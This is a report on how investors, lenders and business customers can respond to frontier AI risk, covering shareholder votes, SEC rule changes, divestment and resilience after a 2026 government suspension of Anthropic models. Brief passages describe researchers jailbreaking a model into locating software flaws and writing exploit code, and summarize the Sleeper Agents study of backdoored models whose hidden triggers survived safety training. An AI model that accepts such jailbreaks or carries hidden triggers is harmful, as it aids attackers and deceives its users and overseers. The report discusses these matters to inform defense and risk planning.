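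NBIM, which manages Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund, was one of the investors that rejected the data-center proposal in 2026. It explained that it does not support a proposal when the company shows no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the issue. NBIM has published detailed expectations for responsible AI, including independent checks on AI systems, so its vote does not mean it is indifferent to the subject. Sponsors who want its support have to identify a specific failure in the company's management or reporting that the proposal would fix.

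Voting against a director puts pressure on a person who can change policy. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) describes a campaign against Stonesifer, a long-serving Amazon director, because the company left some shareholder proposals off the ballot. NBIM voted for her, and she kept her seat.

At Meta, NBIM opposed the re-election of John Elkann. He won 83% of all votes, but only 45% excluding Zuckerberg's. Meta had disclosed that Elkann attended at least 70% of board and committee meetings, while nearly all the other directors attended at least 75%. Investors often oppose directors for poor attendance, so the result is weak evidence of concern about AI. But it shows that outside shareholders can embarrass a board they cannot remove, especially if they publish their reasons.

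Microsoft's shareholders can win a vote because no founder controls the company. Its 2026 meeting is on December 8, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026). GeekWire reported that two human rights proposals each won more than a quarter of the votes at the December 2025 meeting. One of them, on whether customers such as armed forces misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services, is on the ballot again. Its sponsors now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

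UAO Research advises large owners to focus on companies with one vote per share, where a coalition can win a vote, and to rely on public criticism and votes against directors at companies that founders control. This is sensible for a fund with limited staff, but it would direct most of the effort away from some of the companies that build the most capable models.

### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

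American shareholders may soon find it much harder to get a proposal onto a ballot. Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying proposal in the voting materials it sends to shareholders. An investor can qualify with as little as $2,000 of shares held for three years. Without the rule, investors might have to pay to contact other shareholders themselves.

The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published in September, would abolish the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's charter and bylaws. The SEC would also let managers vote on proposals that investors raise at the meeting but that the company left out of its materials. Managers would cast these votes on behalf of shareholders who return a voting form and don't opt out on it.

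The SEC argues that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule, since state law normally determines what shareholders may vote on. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports the SEC's estimate that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. Supporters of abolishing it can also point to proposals that get almost no support, such as one on viewpoint diversity at Alphabet that got 0.16% of the vote.

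James McRitchie, a shareholder activist who opposes the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that linked passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would explain. The study is good evidence for the value of proposals that pass on subjects such as voting rights, but it does not show that a report on AI is worth having, especially one that a majority rejects.

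The savings are tiny for the largest AI companies. Meta made a profit of $60.5 billion in 2025, so the estimated annual saving for all American companies combined is less than Meta's profit for six hours. Cost is a better argument for small companies, but the SEC's case rests first on its legal authority, and a court may have to decide whether it has that authority.

State law may give investors much weaker rights than the federal rule does. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets listed companies reject proposals from shareholders who own less than $1 million or 3% of the shares, whichever is worth less. McRitchie also warns that boards can often change a company's bylaws without a shareholder vote.

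Public comments closed on November 20, and the SEC could adopt the change before the main 2027 annual meeting season. McRitchie wants the current rule to apply to proposals investors have already submitted. These include the SOC Investment Group's requests that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle report the return on their AI spending.

A company can also voluntarily preserve shareholders' right to make proposals. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that Microsoft has agreed to do so. The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, which has filed similar ones at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Conservative activists and Catholic nuns both use this right at Microsoft, though they disagree about what the company should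 report.

### Lending conditions

A lender can influence a company without holding a majority of votes, because it can refuse to lend on the terms offered. A loan agreement could require a developer to report serious incidents promptly or retain an outside evaluator. Breaking the agreement might raise the interest rate or allow the lender to demand early repayment.

A small change in the interest rate would have little effect. A quarter-point penalty on a $10 billion loan costs the developer $25 million a year, while the delay in the running example costs it $1 billion. Refusing to renew the loan could matter far more. In July 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Within weeks South Africa had to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt. Chase acted mainly because it feared for its money, but it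 put more immediate pressure on the country than years of shareholder campaigns had.

AI companies now rely more on lenders because they are borrowing heavily to build data centers. Banks and private lenders can negotiate detailed terms, while buyers of ordinary corporate bonds usually accept standard terms. The strongest companies could reject stricter conditions because plenty of other investors want their bonds.

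### Refusing to invest

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen concluded that selling a company's shares usually raises its cost of capital too little to change what the company does. Other investors buy the shares, and they need only a slightly higher return to hold a little more of one company.

A simple model of the stock market shows why. If a fraction λ of investors' money refuses to hold a company, the extra return that the remaining investors require is roughly

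a × w × v × λ/(1−λ)

Here a measures investors' dislike of risk, w is the company's share of the market, and v is the variance of the part of its return that does not move with other shares. If that part has a standard deviation of 40% a year, v is 0.16. In this example, a is 2 and w is 0.5%, the developer's weight in the fund's portfolio.

| Share of money that refuses to invest | Rise in the developer's cost of share capital |
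|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.16 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.64 percentage points |
| 90% | 1.44 percentage points |

Investors holding about 86% of all capital would have to boycott an AI developer to raise its cost of capital by one percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise found that it would take more than 80%. If investors holding 10% boycotted a developer that raised $10 billion by selling shares, the boycott would cost it less than $2 million a year.

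Some evidence suggests a larger effect. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had returned about 3% a year more than comparable shares, as expected if many investors avoid them. Later researchers attributed much of the difference to other features, such as high profitability. The model also fits private funding rounds poorly, because few investors can supply billions of dollars and a developer may struggle to replace one that withdraws.

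A higher cost of capital might not make a developer safer. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when raising money became harder. A developer short of money could similarly cut safety testing before its next launch. A fund that sells its shares also gives up its vote, probably to a buyer who cares less about the danger.

### Anthropic's share offering as a test of demand

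Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic risk in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering. Before the sale, the SOC Investment Group asked three of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the offering, and urged pension funds to be cautious. SOC's concerns about newly listed AI companies include their operations and governance as well as the danger of their technology.

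In its IPO on November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion in total, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press (November 2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?" (December 2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026).

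The warnings didn't prevent a record sale. They may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what buyers would have paid without them. If investors had priced in a 25% chance of losing everything, the discount would have been about $28 a share, less than the price rose between its November low and December 4.

Anthropic's leaders had also warned publicly about such risks for years, so many investors had already made up their minds. Index funds had little choice, because they have to buy a company once their index includes it.

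The banks' records would be better evidence because they could show whether large investors reduced or withdrew their orders after reading the prospectus, and some of those investors may have explained why. The sale alone shows that enough buyers accepted the risk at $83, but not how they valued it.

### Public policy and a compact of asset owners

Pressure on one company can make it lose its lead, but a law that applies to every developer avoids this problem. Diversified investors have good reason to support such a law because they own shares in several developers and don't mind which one leads. They can also tell lawmakers what information they need to judge the risk. Yet PRI found that investors were largely absent from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

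Before governments act, large pension and sovereign funds could also agree to ask every developer for the same things, such as access for outside evaluators, prompt reports of serious incidents and a published statement of what test result would stop a release. The funds would share the cost, so each would be less tempted to leave the work to others.

The Sullivan Principles are a useful precedent. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, published them in 1977 for American companies operating in South Africa. Signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay Black and white employees equally for equal work, and train and promote more Black employees. Twelve companies signed at first, and well over a hundred eventually did. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded their progress, relying heavily on the companies' own reports, and many universities and pension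 funds used the grades to decide which shares to keep.

The principles improved conditions for some workers, and in 1986 Congress made a similar code compulsory for larger American employers in South Africa. But apartheid continued, and in 1987 Sullivan declared that the principles had not achieved enough and called on American companies to leave. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan later found that the wider financial boycott had little visible effect on the share prices of the companies involved, which fits Berk and van Binsbergen's argument.

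A compact would work best for practices within each company's control. American companies could desegregate a factory but not repeal South Africa's laws, and an AI developer can likewise admit outside evaluators on its own but cannot end the race with its rivals. The compact would also need graders with access to unreleased models and internal records, because a developer's own report could omit problems its staff missed.

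A compact asking all developers to slow down could be challenged under competition law. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to push coal companies to cut output. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in 2025. Requests for testing and incident reports are much less likely to look like an agreement to restrict supply.

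The funds would also have to decide how to respond if a developer refuses. Selling its shares would have little effect, and voting against its directors would fail where founders have control. They could instead refuse to buy its new bonds unless it accepted the reporting terms. This would work only if the signatories made up a large part of the market for those bonds, so they should add up how much they usually buy before making the threat.

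## Limiting a company's dependence on AI suppliers

Business customers have less say than shareholders in how a developer builds its models. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions can't make the model safer, but it can decide how much of its work would stop if the model became unavailable. In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models became unavailable without warning.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

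Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. Anthropic later released the 5.2 versions the same way.

On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The Commerce Department was using export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

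The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that it should have refused to look for. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

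Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. But if its comparison is right, the order cut customers off from a useful product even though attackers could still get the same ability from other models.

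On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored that model the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services did not yet have a date for regaining access.

The restored Fable also had a new filter. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often, and those then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that had used Fable to find bugs would have had to test it again.

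Most customers coped easily because Anthropic's other models kept working and, as Forrester's *Total Recall* points out, few companies had built a three-day-old model into their products. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) also judged the immediate effect limited. Both firms reasoned from the timing and did not count losses, but they sell advice on this kind of risk, so they had little reason to understate the damage. An order six months after the release could have done far more harm.

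### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced a similar problem before its launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff on June 24 that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

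About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not such tight limits. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case (Fortune (2026)). However, the request came less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making this process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

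OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after what Altman called "many changes" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Customers outside the first group kept what they already had, but some of their competitors got the new model up to 13 days earlier. A company that plans a product around an unreleased model should allow for such a delay.

### Preparing to lose a model

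A company can start by listing every process that uses AI, the model behind it and what would happen if that model became unavailable. The list should include models inside purchased software, because a payroll tool and a customer-service tool from different vendors may both rely on Claude. Forrester advises asking vendors which models they use and whether they have tested substitutes. Gartner suggests ranking processes by how critical they are, how much the AI does alone, how easily staff can reverse its actions and how much the work depends on one model. An agent that approves loans would rank far above a tool that summarizes meetings.

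Staff can test a substitute on past work. If it handles 80% of 1,000 old cases correctly, its true success rate on similar cases is probably within 2.5 percentage points of that. With only 100 cases, the margin is about 8 points. The company needs to repeat the test when either model changes, and it may have to rewrite its instructions, since wording that works well with one model can work poorly with another. Gartner warns against simply accepting the supplier's automatic replacement, which may behave differently. If no substitute is good enough for a process, people have to take over or the work has to stop.

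AI agents need limits even when a company's AI supply is secure. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $200 each without approval. If it malfunctions and issues one every second, it can give away $720,000 in an hour. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it in under two minutes. The agent should not be able to change its own limits, and a person should approve anything hard to reverse, such as deleting records or sending a large payment. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that bars a new agent from all financial transactions until reviewers have tried to talk it into exceeding its authority. A company that switches models in an emergency should tighten these limits again, because it tested them with a different model.

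Contracts can require notice before a supplier changes or retires a model, but a notice clause would not have helped in June, when Anthropic itself had no warning. A customer also needs the right to stop paying, leave without a penalty and take its data if a model is suddenly withdrawn. It should check whether the force majeure clause, which excuses a supplier from its obligations after events outside its control, covers government orders. Many insurers now exclude AI, so the customer's own policy may not cover its losses. Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, so a tested substitute matters more to them.

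Finally, the company can rehearse losing access to a model by switching off the one behind a single process on an ordinary working day and recording how long the change takes, how much work gets done and which tasks nobody remembers how to do. A second rehearsal could cut off only employees who are foreign nationals, as the June order would have done if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises customers to consider whether they need such checks themselves. A company should involve employment and privacy lawyers before it collects information about nationality.

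### What a substitute is worth

Suppose a company earns $10 million a day and 30% of that depends on one model. If it loses the model for 19 days, as Anthropic's customers did, it loses

19 × 30% × $10 million = $57 million

A substitute that restores 80% of the lost earnings saves $45.6 million. If the chance of such a loss is 10% a year, keeping the substitute ready is worth up to $4.56 million a year.

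The 10% yearly chance is a guess, because there has been only one withdrawal like June's. At 2%, the substitute is worth about $0.9 million a year. A board can avoid guessing the chance by working backward from the substitute's cost, as in the earlier example of a testing program. If the substitute costs $1 million a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance of the loss is above 2.2%.

If the company needs three days to switch, the substitute works for only 16 days and saves $38.4 million. Some customers may wait and buy later, in which case the company loses less than $57 million and should spend less on protection.

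### When everyone has the same fallback

This calculation assumes the substitute will be available. But other companies make the same plans, and there are few leading developers to choose from.

Suppose one developer handles 40% of all business use of AI and a rival handles 30%, with enough spare computing to take on another 3%. If the first developer's models become unavailable and all its customers turn to the rival, each gets only 7.5% of what it needs. The company in the example would then recover 6% of its lost earnings (7.5% of 80%), or about $3.4 million instead of $45.6 million. The company could not discover this problem by testing the substitute on its own, because the rival has enough spare computing when only one company switches.

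A company can reserve backup computing capacity with a rival supplier, but that supplier can't honestly promise the same spare machines to every customer. The company also has to pay for the reserved capacity in years when nothing goes wrong.

A company's fallback model may also fail for the same reason as its main model. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. In late June 2026, the US government was restricting the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, over similar fears about cyberattacks. Customers who had lost Fable could still use GPT-5.5, but most could not move to GPT-5.6.

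Different fallbacks protect against different failures:

| Fallback | Does it work if one model is withdrawn? | If the developer shuts down? | If the usual cloud provider fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Yes | No | Only on another cloud |
| Rival's model on the same cloud | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rival's model on another cloud | Yes, if it has room | Yes, if it has room | Yes, if it has room |
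| Downloaded model on the company's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff working by hand | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if they can reach their files |

The cheapest option, an older model from the same developer, would have been enough in June but would be useless if the developer went bankrupt after an accident.

### What financial regulators propose

Financial regulators have thought about this problem more than most, because a bank that can't operate can harm other banks. The FSB published a draft of 12 non-binding recommended practices in June 2026, two days before the order to Anthropic. It published the final version in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*.

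The draft recommends that financial firms record which AI suppliers they depend on, negotiate rights to information and audits, and prepare an exit plan for important uses. The plan could rely on another supplier or on staff doing the work by hand. If a supplier won't provide enough information, the firm can test the model more itself, restrict it to low-risk work or decide not to use it. The draft also suggests asking suppliers how they would cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

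Most of this advice concerns one firm at a time, so 50 banks could each follow it and still all choose the same fallback. The draft's best answer is joint exercises with AI suppliers, in which many banks could try to switch at once and find out how much capacity there is. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also called for resilience among critical suppliers (FSB, 2026).

Supervisors need to know each bank's backup AI supplier to see whether several banks would rely on the same one. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2025 that dependence on outside suppliers was particularly hard to monitor because data were limited. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and lets European supervisors directly oversee suppliers they consider critical. The supervisors' first list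 of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could use the registers to count how many banks would turn to the same developer in an emergency.

### Downloadable models as a fallback

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A company that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's ongoing permission to use it, and the developer can't change the model without the company noticing. The company's data also stay on its own machines. If the company rents computers from a cloud provider instead, it gives up some of this independence and may struggle to get them when demand is high.

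Many of the strongest downloadable models, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, come from China. They usually trail the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, but a fallback does not have to be the best. A process that worked well with an older closed model may run just as well on a current downloadable one, though the company has to test this on its own work.

In a November 2026 report, the chairs of two US House committees raised security concerns about these models. Those concerns have some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A customer could therefore test a downloaded model thoroughly and still miss a hidden trigger.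 The experiment shows that such sabotage is possible. It does not show that any Chinese developer has done it, and a closed American model could also hide a trigger.

A backup model that runs a few days a year exposes a company to less risk than a model built into its products, and is easier to replace. Forrester recommends exploring foreign suppliers as backups, but cautions that switching to a foreign model exchanges one government's control for another's, and sees a more direct risk of state access with Chinese models. For many American companies, a downloadable American model is the better emergency choice, even if it is less capable. A company can use it to draft letters or sort claims without giving it access to payments or passwords, which limits the harm if the model turns out to be unsafe.

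### The cost of adopting too slowly

A company could avoid all these problems by not using AI, but it would also lose AI's benefits. The FSB notes that a financial firm without AI may be worse at detecting fraud, and that AI can help defend against cyberattacks as well as carry them out. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average, and that newer and less skilled workers gained most.

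Speeding up one task does not always get finished work to customers sooner, because the work may just wait longer for the next step, such as a manager's approval. A company should therefore estimate the loss from delaying AI adoption by how much work it finishes, not by how busy its staff become.

Even a modest gain from AI can outweigh the risk of losing a supplier. The company in the example earns $3.65 billion a year. If AI adds 1% to that, delaying adoption by a year costs $36.5 million. If the company has no substitute, the expected loss from a 19-day withdrawal is $5.7 million a year. On these figures, AI is worth adopting if it adds more than about 0.16% to earnings. Errors, stolen data and badly behaved agents would raise that threshold, and could raise it a great deal for some uses.

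Waiting to adopt a new model makes more sense than waiting to adopt AI in general. Companies that were still testing Fable on June 12 lost little, because their important work ran on older models. If moving to the newest model would gain a company $20,000 a day, waiting 60 days costs $1.2 million. That may be a reasonable price for a critical process, because it gives the company time to test both the new model and its substitute. Meanwhile, the company can use the new model for work that could be interrupted without serious harm.
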